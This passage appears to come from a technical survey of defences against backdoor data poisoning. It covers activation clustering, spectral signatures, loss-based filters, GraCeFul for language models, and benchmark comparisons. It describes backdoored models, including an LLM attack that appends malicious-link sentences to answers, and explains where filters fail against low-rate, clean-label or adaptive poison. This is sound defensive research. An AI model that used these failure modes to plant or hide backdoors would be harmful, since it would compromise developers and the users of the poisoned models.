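*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. After Fine-Pruning or channel Lipschitz pruning, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high level of attack success. Attack success rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. The paper concludes that pruning suppresses a backdoor without removing its underlying structure. However,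 the comparison did not include a model that had never been poisoned, and 50 examples might have been enough to backdoor such a model too. Souly and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo with a similar number.

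## How data-inspection defences find poisoned examples

Pruning or fine-tuning can leave traces of a backdoor in a model, so a defender who still has the training data may prefer to find and remove the poisoned examples, then retrain. If the attacker has changed labels, the defender could in principle check every label, but Guo and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of manual work or an efficient labelling tool. Data-inspection defences use a neural network to narrow the search. A backdoored network gives a poisoned example the same label as clean examples in the attacker's target class, but for a different reason. This difference can appear in the network's activations, its gradients or its errors during training.

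### Activation clustering

The sticky-note attack of Chen and colleagues illustrates the idea behind activation clustering. A backdoored network recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs. In a poisoned picture, it detects the features of a stop sign together with a sticky note. Activation clustering looks for two such patterns within one class:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
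2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Separate the examples by label and treat each class on its own.
4. Reduce each example's activations to ten numbers.
5. Split each class into two groups with k-means.
6. Decide whether either group is poison.
7. Remove or relabel the poisoned group and retrain.

Step 4 is necessary because distances become less informative in many dimensions. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Keeping six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as keeping ten. K-means starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats until the groups stop changing.

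The method depends on clustering the network's activations rather than its raw inputs. In Chen and colleagues' test on MNIST digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations put 99.97% of the examples in the right group, compared with only 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

### Telling poison from an ordinary split

K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so everything depends on step 6. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

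- **Reclassification:** retrain the network without the suspected group, then use it to classify that group. Divide the number of examples that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison, because a network that has never seen the poison should classify a stop sign with a note on it as a stop sign.
- **Relative size:** set the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and flag any group smaller than that. Clean classes tend to split more evenly.
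- **Silhouette score:** measure how well two groups fit the class. For each example, a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The example's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the class's score is the average. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the smaller group is suspect.

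Suppose a class of 1,000 speed-limit signs splits into groups of 900 and 100. A defender who expects at most 15% poison would flag the smaller group because it is 10% of the class. If its examples are typically at distance 2 from each other and 5 from the rest, their silhouette scores are high, at about (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. After retraining without these 100 pictures, the network might label 92 of them "stop" and three "speed limit", for a reclassification score of 3/92, or about 0.03. A clean class that splits 520 to 480, with typical distances of 4.6 and 5, passes the size test and has a silhouette score of about 0.08.

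A rare but legitimate subgroup could also produce the 900-to-100 split. If 100 of the speed-limit signs were photographed at night, they might form a small, compact group that fails both the size test and the silhouette test. They may also fail reclassification, because the retrained network was trained without any night photographs of speed-limit signs. It might label 30 of them correctly and 60 as stop signs, for a score of 0.5. Deleting the group would make the final model worse at recognising speed-limit signs at night.

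Chen and colleagues' results include a mild case of this. After they removed one group of clean 5s from MNIST and retrained the network, it classified only 57% of that group correctly. The group's score was still a safe 9.4, because no single wrong digit accounted for many of the mistakes.

A person can settle doubtful cases by looking at the group. Chen and colleagues suggest using a mosaic or an average image of each group for pictures, and a list of each group's main topics for text.

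### What the tests on digits, signs and reviews showed

Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in three datasets, including LISA, a collection of traffic signs, and Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews. The poison rates in the table are shares of each attacked class, not of the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Poison in attacked class | Examples sorted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
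| MNIST | Each digit with a corner pattern, labelled as the next digit | 10%, 15% or 33% | Nearly 100% |
| MNIST with 7, 8 and 9 merged | 4s, 5s and 6s labelled as the merged class | 15% | 99.9% |
| LISA | Stop signs with a note, labelled "speed limit" | 15% or 33% | 100% |
| LISA | Stop and speed-limit signs labelled "warning" | 30% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Positive reviews signed "travelerthehorse", labelled negative | 10% | 100% |

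The merged digits and the warning signs were meant to be hard cases, since both classes contain several natural subgroups, but the clustering still separated the poisoned examples from the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because an accurate network has to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs, whereas training does not require it to distinguish a 7 from an 8 once both have the same label.

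These were high poison rates. Chen and colleagues could not plant the traffic-sign backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the speed-limit class, so the experiment does not show how well the method finds rarer poisoned examples.

Deciding which groups were poisoned was harder than separating them. The poisoned warning signs split 29% to 71%, almost the same as two clean MNIST classes that split 30% to 70%. The warning signs' silhouette score was 0.09 with and without poison. Only the reclassification test clearly identified the poisoned groups. Across all the classes tested, its scores were at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it, although it requires an extra training run.

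Relabelling poisoned examples can be quicker than removing them and retraining the model. In one experiment, researchers took an MNIST model trained on data that was 33% poisoned, gave the poisoned digits their correct labels, and continued training on those digits alone. This took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. Error rates on a mix of clean and triggered digits fell from above 31% to 1.6% or less.

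### Spectral signatures

Activation clustering divides a class into two groups. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead rank the examples in each class by how unusual they are:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record each example's activations, r, in a late layer.
2. In each class, subtract the class average, r̄, from every example's activations.
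3. Find the direction v, of length 1, in which these centred activations vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((r − r̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number the attacker could have poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

The direction in which a class's activations vary most can reveal poison, because a separate group of poisoned examples adds variance in the direction between it and the clean examples. If a share p of the class is poisoned and the average activations of the two groups are a distance D apart, the added variance is p(1 − p)D². With p = 10% and D = 10, it is 9. If the variance within each group is 1 in this direction and at most 4 in any other, the total of 10 makes this the direction of greatest variance. The class average is a distance of 1 from the clean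 average and 9 from the poisoned average. If each example's score is its squared distance from the class average along this direction, clean examples have an average score of about 2 and poisoned ones about 82.

If only 1% of the class is poisoned, the poison adds 0.99 to the variance, for a total of 1.99. This is less than the natural variance of 4, so step 3 picks a direction unrelated to the attack.

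Tran and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the standard deviation of both groups is at most σ in every direction, the scores separate the groups almost completely when D is at least σ × √(6/p). This guarantee requires a distance of about 7.7σ for 10% poison and 24.5σ for 1%, though the method can also work at smaller distances.

The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, an overall poison rate of about 0.5% or 1%. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. Attack success is given as a percentage.

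| Attack | Images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images missed | Attack success after | Attack success on a clean network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planes labelled as birds | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Planes labelled as birds | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cars labelled as cats | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cars labelled as cats | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
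| Cats labelled as horses | 250 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Cats labelled as horses | 500 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The filter missed the most images when the attack was weakest. A network that has only partly learned a trigger reacts less strongly to it, so the poisoned activations stand out less. The missed images did little harm in these tests because 57 were too few to plant the backdoor again.

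The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of pets, which increased the natural variation within the class. It found every poisoned car image in that class in all eight runs. Like activation clustering, it failed when applied to raw pixels.

A drawback is that the method removes data even when there has been no attack. Guo and colleagues note that it has no step for deciding whether the training set is poisoned. For an expected 500 poisoned images, the rule removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all, of which at least 7,000 are clean.

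Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it examined succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poison rate of 1%. Attackers can therefore use low poison rates, where the variance test is weakest.

### Filtering by training loss

Defences can also identify poisoned examples by how quickly a network fits them. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and trained a network on each version. In every case, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The network fits poisoned images faster because one simple rule works for all of them, whereas it has to learn many features to fit clean images.

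The obvious filter would remove the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs. Li and colleagues found that this does not work well. The averages conceal some poisoned images with a high loss, and several attacks need only 50 or 100 images to succeed. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. Their method, anti-backdoor learning, therefore widens the gap before selecting any images:

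1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train normally on images with a loss above 0.5, but reverse the update for images below 0.5, which pushes their loss back up. Clean images tend to stay near 0.5, while poisoned ones still fall below it because the network learns them so quickly.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the other 80 epochs, train to reduce the loss on the remaining 99% and to increase it on the 1%.

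With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, the defence sets aside only 500 images, so at least 4,500 poisoned ones remain in ordinary training. It can still work because the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, so increasing the loss on a few of them weakens the connection between trigger and class for all of them.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. It was least effective against an attack that combines two ordinary images, which still succeeded 29.8% of the time. An attack that uses a blended pattern succeeded 16.2% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that patterns mixed into the background are harder to isolate because they resemble natural features of clean images. At a poison rate of 50%, attack success stayed below 28% for all four attacks tested, but at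 70% it exceeded 60% for two of them.

This method looks for examples with low losses, whereas Du and colleagues' clipped model had high losses on poisoned digits because it had not learned the backdoor. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) found in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* that, even in ordinary training, networks learned some kinds of poisoned images faster than clean ones and others more slowly. The networks learned one blended pattern more slowly than clean images when the poison rate was low and faster when it was high.

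The BaDLoss method looks for images with unusually high or low losses. The defender mixes 250 trusted images into the training set and records every image's loss after each of 30 epochs. The defender then scores each untrusted image by the average distance between its sequence of losses and the 50 closest sequences from trusted images, removes the 40% of images with the highest scores, and retrains.

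Suppose a typical trusted image has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 over three epochs. A poisoned image that the network learns quickly might have losses of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0, and one that it learns slowly might have losses of 2.3, 2.2 and 2.0. If we treat each sequence as a point in three dimensions, the poisoned images are 1.6 and 1.7 away from the trusted one. A filter that removed only images with low losses would miss the one learned slowly.

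### Several attacks at once

Data collected from the web could contain poison from several unrelated attackers. Alex and colleagues simulated this by planting seven backdoors at once in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Networks learned most of the backdoors, with little loss of clean accuracy. The table shows percentages averaged over the attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | GTSRB, attack success | GTSRB, clean accuracy |
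| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.1 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 97.1 |
| Activation clustering | 83.2 | 91.8 | 88.8 | 97.8 |
| Spectral signatures | 46.4 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 96.6 |
| Low-loss filter | 63.9 | 90.7 | 86.2 | 97.1 |
| BaDLoss | 8.0 | 88.4 | 10.3 | 94.8 |

One attack can also make another more effective. A single-pixel trigger on GTSRB worked 1% of the time by itself but 93% of the time alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that a patch trigger in the same corner made the network more sensitive to that area.

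The comparison favours BaDLoss in some ways. It was the only method in the table given trusted images, and it removed 40% of the data, whereas spectral signatures and the low-loss filter each removed 15%. On CIFAR-10, 40% is 20,000 images. Alex and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the data was poisoned, so at least 16,000 of the removed images were clean. A fairer test would let every method remove the same number of images.

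Alex and colleagues also did not always test the other methods in their best form. For the low-loss filter, they modified anti-backdoor learning to remove images and retrain from scratch, because the original unlearning step was unstable in their tests. For activation clustering, they used the silhouette test instead of the reclassification test that Chen and colleagues recommend.

### Where filtering fails

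Alex and colleagues also tested each attack separately, making it clearer which kinds of poison are hard to find. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 after filtering and retraining, in per cent.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Low-loss filter | BaDLoss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-pixel patch | 500 | 92.9 | 86.9 | 88.6 | 92.4 | 1.0 |
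| Single pixel | 500 | 67.1 | 54.6 | 1.3 | 57.9 | 0.9 |
| Optimised pattern | 25 | 75.6 | 91.0 | 33.9 | 81.6 | 0.7 |
| Faint stripes, correct labels | 500 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 23.5 | 39.1 | 19.9 |

Activation clustering has trouble separating very small amounts of poison because k-means looks for the split that most reduces the examples' squared distances from their group's centre. Cutting a bell-shaped class through the middle reduces the average squared distance by about 0.64σ², where σ is the standard deviation. Separating the poison reduces it by about p(1 − p)D², where p is the poisoned fraction of the class and D is the distance between the centres of the poisoned and clean examples. If p is 10%, separating the poison is the better split once D is about 2.7σ. If only 25 of about 5,000 images are poisoned, D has to be more than 11σ. This calculation ignores the dimension reduction in step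 4, but it shows why k-means can put rare poison in the same group as many clean images.

Activation clustering and the low-loss filter largely failed to remove the single-pixel trigger, but spectral signatures removed it almost completely. Tran and colleagues had also included single pixels in their own tests of spectral signatures. The method failed against the larger four-pixel patch, however, so a trigger's size does not reliably predict how easily a filter will find it.

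Correctly labelled poison was the hardest to remove. None of the four methods reduced attack success for the faint stripes, although the attack was weak to begin with. On GTSRB, however, the stripes worked 57% of the time without a defence. Spectral signatures reduced this to 6.8%, but with BaDLoss it was 60.7%.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests the spectral-signature filter on poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the attacker's class and have the right labels. The researchers applied the filter to the class they knew contained the 100 poisoned images and set it to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the 100, and in the best case it found almost half. Chen and colleagues' explanation of why clustering works also accounts for this failure. Mislabelled stop signs stand out among speed-limit signs because the network has to distinguish the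 two classes, but correctly labelled poison belongs in its class and may have similar activations to the rest.

Results for patterns that cover the whole image are less consistent. When Li and colleagues used activation clustering and spectral signatures to pick out the most suspicious 1% of CIFAR-10, both worked well on two attacks, including the BadNets patch, but poorly on a blended pattern and three other attacks. In Alex and colleagues' tests, spectral signatures reduced the success rate of two blended patterns to below 2%. Their filter removed 15% of the data, so it could be much less precise and still catch most of the poison.

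Specialised filters can do better on particular attacks. Guo and colleagues list one designed for single-pixel triggers, which detected between 96.2% and 98.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of the clean ones. Another, designed for correctly labelled poison, detected all of it and flagged fewer than 5% of clean images. A defender who does not know which kind of attack to expect would have to run several such filters, and each would remove some clean data.

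The clean data that a filter removes may not be a random sample. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss is more likely to flag images from rare classes, because the network's losses on them are less stable.

More generally, an attacker who knows the defence can design poison that reduces the separation these methods need.

Even a perfect filter for poisoned examples cannot remove weaknesses that come from clean data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models and found 315 patterns that worked like triggers. In one image network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network assign 93.8% of test images to a single class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the answer for 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the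 composition of the training data. Retraining to harden the model can remove them.

### Filtering data for generative language models

Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine one class at a time, but a chatbot's training data has no classes. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraCeFul, a method for such data. The researchers, some of whom had developed MuScleLoRA, studied an attack on question-answering data in which poisoned questions contain a trigger and their answers end with an extra sentence telling the reader to click a malicious link.

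GraCeFul compares the examples' gradients. It runs before fine-tuning begins, so the defender does not have to train a backdoored model first:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the model's final weight matrix, which turns its internal activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to the gradient and keep only the lowest frequencies.
3. Reduce the result to 32 numbers.
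4. Split all the examples into two groups according to the direction in which these numbers point.
5. Remove the smaller group.

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) contains only the lowest frequency, while (1, −1, 1, −1) consists mostly of high frequencies. Frequency here describes how the numbers vary across the gradient matrix, whereas in the argument for MuScleLoRA it described how a model's output varies with its input.

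In Llama-2-7B, the final weight matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so each gradient contains about 131 million numbers. After the transform, GraCeFul keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns, which leaves about two million numbers.

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets at a poison rate of 10%. The triggers were a few odd words, a whole sentence, or two words placed in different parts of the prompt. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 82% to 99% of the time on Llama-2-7B. After filtering, the success rate was 0% for all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger. Wu and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected output, so they describe their success rates as lower bounds.

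The closest competitor was CUBE, an earlier filter that clusters a model's hidden states after training on the poisoned data. It also reduced attack success to 0%, but it removed more clean examples than GraCeFul did. On the FreebaseQA dataset, with odd words as the trigger, CUBE removed about three clean examples for every poisoned one, judging by its published scores. On WebQA, a smaller set of questions, clean accuracy was 47.2% without a defence, 45.7% with GraCeFul and 38.1% with CUBE.

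GraCeFul found at least 98% of the poisoned examples on every dataset except WebQA. On WebQA it missed 11% to 13% of them, but the backdoor still failed, and GraCeFul removed almost no clean examples. GraCeFul took 40 minutes to filter one dataset, compared with 114 minutes for CUBE and 252 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues attribute the separation to differences in how models learn backdoors and ordinary tasks. A simpler explanation may be that all the poisoned answers end with the same sentence. The model has not yet learned the backdoor when GraCeFul computes the gradients, so the gradients of the poisoned examples all push it towards the same few tokens. If this explains the separation, an attacker who worded the malicious sentence differently each time might be harder to detect.

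It is also unclear how much the frequency step contributes. The order of tokens in a vocabulary is largely arbitrary, so a smooth pattern across neighbouring rows has no obvious meaning, and the transform may just be a convenient way to compress the gradient. Wu and colleagues' ablation study, which changes one part of the method at a time, varies the layer and the clustering algorithm but not the frequency step. Changing the clustering algorithm made little difference. Using weights from the last attention layer also worked, but with weights from the first attention layer, attack success remained between 60% and 99%.

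GraCeFul removes the smaller group without testing whether its examples are poisoned, so on clean data it would delete legitimate examples. It also needs access to the model's weights, and storing the compressed gradients of 10,000 examples at four bytes per number would take about 80 gigabytes of memory.

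## How the two groups of defences compare and combine

Filtering the data and restricting the model are closely related in theory. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, anyone who can filter out poisoned data well enough can also learn a model that resists backdoors, and vice versa.

### Filtering and robust learning

Both proofs use the robust loss, the share of examples a model gets wrong when an attacker can add the most damaging permitted trigger to each one. A model is correct on a spam email only if it answers "spam" without a trigger and with every permitted trigger. The learning problem is to find a model with a low robust loss on new data, given a partly poisoned training set. The filtering problem is to find a subset of that training set on which minimising the robust loss produces such a model.

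Theorem 17 shows that a filter can be used to build a learner when at most one third of the training set is poison. The filter must keep at least a fraction 1 − ε of the clean examples, where ε is at most 10%, and some model must have a robust loss of roughly ε on the filtered data. The learner then minimises the robust loss on that data.

A rough calculation shows why this works. If at most a third of the examples are poison, the whole training set is at most 1.5 times as large as its clean part. A robust loss of 2% on the subset therefore means errors on at most 3% of the clean examples. If the filter also deleted 2% of the clean examples, the model fails on at most 5% of them in total. With enough clean data, the model will do about as well on new inputs.

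Theorem 18 shows that robust learning makes filtering possible when up to one sixth of the training data is poisoned. It assumes an algorithm that can learn a robust model even when outliers make up twice that share, or one third. Intuitively, the defender can compare this model's answers with the training labels and drop the examples where they differ. For example, a robust model still recognises a triggered spam email as spam, which conflicts with the attacker's "not spam" label. Manoj and Blum describe the factor of two between the theorems as a limitation of their analysis, so neither fraction is a point at which real defences are known to fail.

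Du and colleagues used the same logic in their experiment with clipped gradients. Their restricted network had not learned the backdoor, so the poisoned digits could be detected by their high losses.

The robust learner in the proofs uses adversarial training, which means it trains against every permitted trigger. A weight penalty or a smaller network only makes some functions harder to learn, so the theorems do not show that weight decay is equivalent to spectral signatures. The robust learner must also know the set of permitted triggers and minimise the worst-case loss over them. Manoj and Blum note that this minimisation may be computationally intractable, although it is feasible for linear classifiers with certain sets of triggers.

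In a small test on MNIST, they found that robust loss on the training set rose with the share of poisoned data, and that models with low robust loss in training also had low robust loss in testing. They leave open how well adversarial training would detect backdoors in deep learning. Since the two problems are nearly equivalent, they suggest that researchers could focus on filtering, which is conceptually simpler.

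### What the shared benchmarks found

No published benchmark seems to compare a weight penalty, gradient clipping or a smaller network with activation clustering on the same attacks. The closest is *BackdoorBench*, which covers defences including activation clustering, spectral signatures, Fine-Pruning and channel Lipschitz pruning. Its main evaluation tests 16 defences against 12 attacks on four image datasets, at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. The paper plots the scores, but the individual figures are on an online leaderboard, so its text is most useful for trends.

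As the poison rate increased, attack success mostly rose against the filtering methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures. Against Fine-Pruning and other methods that fine-tune on trusted images, it rose at first and then fell sharply. A comparison at a 10% poison rate therefore favours fine-tuning, while one at an intermediate rate may not.

*BackdoorBench* attributes the rise for filters to the larger number of poisoned images they miss. Another likely reason is that both filters are designed for cases where poisoned images are a minority of the target class. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, an attacker relabels 5,000 images, so the target class contains about as many poisoned images as clean ones. A filter that deletes the smaller group could then delete the clean images.

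The fall for fine-tuning may partly be an artefact. In one clean-label attack, the backdoored network classified 99% of the trusted images correctly at a 5% poison rate, but only 92% at 10%. *BackdoorBench* argues that a network with more left to learn from clean data changes more during fine-tuning, which disrupts the backdoor. But each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so a clean-label attack at a 10% poison rate alters every image in its class, which few real attackers could do. The network therefore trains on no unaltered images of that class, which probably explains most of the lost accuracy.

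Abad and colleagues provide exact figures for a different set of methods. They tested spectral signatures but not activation clustering, weight penalties, DP-SGD or pruning. The table shows averages on CIFAR-100, in per cent. Incompatibility clustering groups training examples to find poison, and Metasift selects a subset likely to be clean. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a suspect model with a cleaner one as its teacher. I-BAU searches for input changes that cause misclassification and trains the model to resist them.

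| Defence | Changes | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 1% | Attack success, 5% | Attack success, 20% | Clean accuracy, 0.5% | Clean accuracy, 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral signatures | Data | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Incompatibility clustering | Data | 55.9 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Metasift | Data | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
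| NAD | Model | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| I-BAU | Model | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |

NAD has the best balance here, and the filters again get worse as the poison rate rises. But CIFAR-100 is a hard test for spectral signatures, because each class has only 500 clean training images. An attacker who relabels 0.5% of the dataset adds 250 images to the target class, so a third of the class is poisoned. The poisoned share rises to half at a 1% poison rate, about 83% at 5% and about 95% at 20%. Once most of a class is poisoned, its clean images are the outliers, and the method may remove them instead.

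The two groups also start with different resources. NAD uses clean images to repair a model the defender has already trained, whereas spectral signatures need no trusted set. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that defences applied before or during training are not directly comparable with those applied afterwards. Their goals can also differ. The repair-stage method that the paper builds on can detect an attack and its target class, but cannot identify the poisoned training images.

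### What the averages and test conditions hide

NAD's average combines very different results. On CIFAR-100, it reduced attack success to 1% or less for some simple triggers but failed against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Narcissus cannot reach a poison rate above 1% on this dataset, so the averages for 5% and 20% leave it out. Part of NAD's apparent improvement at high poison rates may come from excluding the attack it handled worst.

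Changing the dataset can reverse the ranking of defences. Metasift was almost useless on CIFAR-100, where the network kept only about 12% accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, it was the only method that worked well, with attack success of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. NAD and I-BAU severely damaged accuracy there. Over 73% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. In *BackdoorBench*, most defences did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets.

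A combined score can hide a poor result too. *BackdoorBench* uses the defence effectiveness rate:

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The formula uses both falls as fractions and counts a rise as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The defence in the earlier example, which reduces attack success from 98% to 10%, scores 0.935 if clean accuracy falls from 94% to 93%, and still scores 0.82 if accuracy falls to 70%.

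A defence can stop a model from giving the attacker's label without restoring the correct one. Robust accuracy measures the share of triggered inputs that receive their correct label. *BackdoorBench* found that the gap between blocking the attack and restoring the correct label was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes. Part of the gap on Tiny ImageNet is unrelated to triggers, since an ordinary ResNet classifies only about 58% of that dataset's clean images correctly. But the gap was also larger on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, than on CIFAR-10, even though clean accuracy is higher on GTSRB.

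High poison rates can make attacks easier to defend against. In one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning set aside the 500 images with the lowest loss. All 500 were poisoned when the poison rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%, so at the lower rate the unlearning step would have used only clean images and left the backdoor in place. *BackdoorBench* lists defending against weak attacks at low poison rates as an open challenge.

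About 67% of defences at security conferences were tested against an adaptive attack, compared with about 55% at AI conferences. Abad and colleagues' own experiments used five standard attacks, none tailored to the defence being tested, so their results probably overstate how well both groups of defences work.

### Choosing settings without seeing the backdoor

Researchers running a benchmark know the trigger and can measure how each setting affects attack success, but a defender has to choose λ, the number of epochs or the number of neurons to prune without that measurement. Abad and colleagues found that most papers report settings found by experiment and give no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar case.

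A common substitute is to limit how much accuracy the model can lose. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) stops pruning once clean accuracy drops by more than 5%. When it clips large weights, it uses the strongest clipping that keeps the drop within the same limit. It fine-tunes for only five epochs, because enough fine-tuning would amount to retraining the model.

A real defender could follow these rules, but the accuracy limit does not determine how much of the backdoor is removed. Liu and colleagues used a similar limit of 4% when they tested pruning alone. Pruning removed one backdoor completely but left the other two partly working. A defender who saw only the clean accuracy could not have told these outcomes apart.

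The choice of settings matters most for pruning. *BackdoorBench* found that the settings of three pruning methods strongly affected both attack success and clean accuracy, whereas those of I-BAU and anti-backdoor learning had little effect on either. With NAD, matching the student model too closely to the teacher severely reduced accuracy, but matching it too loosely left a blended-pattern backdoor in place.

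Filters also have settings that depend on the attack. Spectral signatures need an estimate of the amount of poison, and activation clustering needs a threshold for the silhouette score. *PiDAn* (2022) tested this threshold and found that clean and poisoned classes both scored between 0.08 and 0.14. A threshold of 0.10 caught more than half of the poisoned classes but also flagged about half of the clean ones. Higher thresholds missed more of the poisoned classes.

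The defender can inspect the examples a filter flags, and a set of stop signs with matching sticky notes is easy to recognise. A complexity penalty doesn't flag any examples to inspect. Defenders could tune either method against a test trigger they plant themselves. But most defences in *BackdoorBench* removed corner patches easily, so a defender who tunes against one may settle on a setting that is too weak for a blended pattern.

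### What each defence requires

The table compares some of the main methods. The accuracy losses come from different experiments on different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. "Points" are percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Defence | Access to training data | Trusted set | Extra training | Settings to choose | Accuracy cost in tests | What the defender learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
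| Weight penalty | Trains on it without inspection | Useful for tuning | One run for each strength tried | λ | Small on two-class image tasks | Nothing |
| DP-SGD | Trains on it without inspection | Not required | Slower training, plus tuning | Clipping limit, noise, batch size, learning rate | 1 to 2 points on film reviews at ε = 8 | Nothing directly, but high losses can point to poison |
| Short or low-rank fine-tuning | Trains on it without inspection | Not required in the basic form | Only for tuning | Rank, learning rate, epochs | Up to about 4 points on film reviews | Nothing |
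| Fine-Pruning or FT-SAM | Not required | Yes | A short period of fine-tuning | Neurons to remove, or size of the weight change | 0 to about 4 points on images | At most, which neurons look suspicious |
| Activation clustering | Every example and label | Not required | One run to record activations, at least one to test groups and retrain | Number of dimensions, thresholds | None on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks, which it failed to stop | Suspected examples and the target class |
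| Spectral signatures | Every example and label | Not required | One run to record activations, one to retrain | Expected amount of poison | 1 point on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks | A ranking of examples in each class |
| BaDLoss | Every example and label | 250 images in the tests | One run to record losses, one to retrain | Share of data to remove | 2 to 3 points on images | A ranking of all examples |

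If the defender has the data but pays another company to train the model and cannot change the training procedure, filtering may be the only option. Many filters need a preliminary training run, which adds little expense for a small image classifier but would be very expensive for a large language model.

### Harm to rare but legitimate examples

Both groups of defences can lower accuracy on rare cases. A filter may delete these cases from the training data because they look unusual, which is a known risk with BaDLoss. If the defence limits model complexity instead, the cases stay in the data, but the model may fail to learn from them.

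Manoj and Blum mention research supporting the "long tail theory", which proposes that much real data consists of unusual examples that a model has to memorise to do well on new inputs. Their measure of memorisation capacity counts only exceptions outside the ordinary data. In theory, therefore, a class of models could learn every rare legitimate case and still be unable to memorise a backdoor. An ordinary weight penalty, however, discourages large weights whether they help the model detect a backdoor trigger, such as a sticky note, or recognise an uncommon road sign.

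The most direct evidence of this drawback comes from Zhu and Qin's experiment with film reviews and news items, in which a narrower bottleneck harmed performance on the rare task far more than on the common one.

There is more evidence of harm from filters. Because of the false alarms in *PiDAn*, deleting the flagged groups would remove part of the data from many clean classes. Alex and colleagues also tested a filter that looks for triggers in an image's frequencies. On CIFAR-10, it made attacks much less successful, down to a low rate, but removed so much data that the retrained network did no better than guessing.

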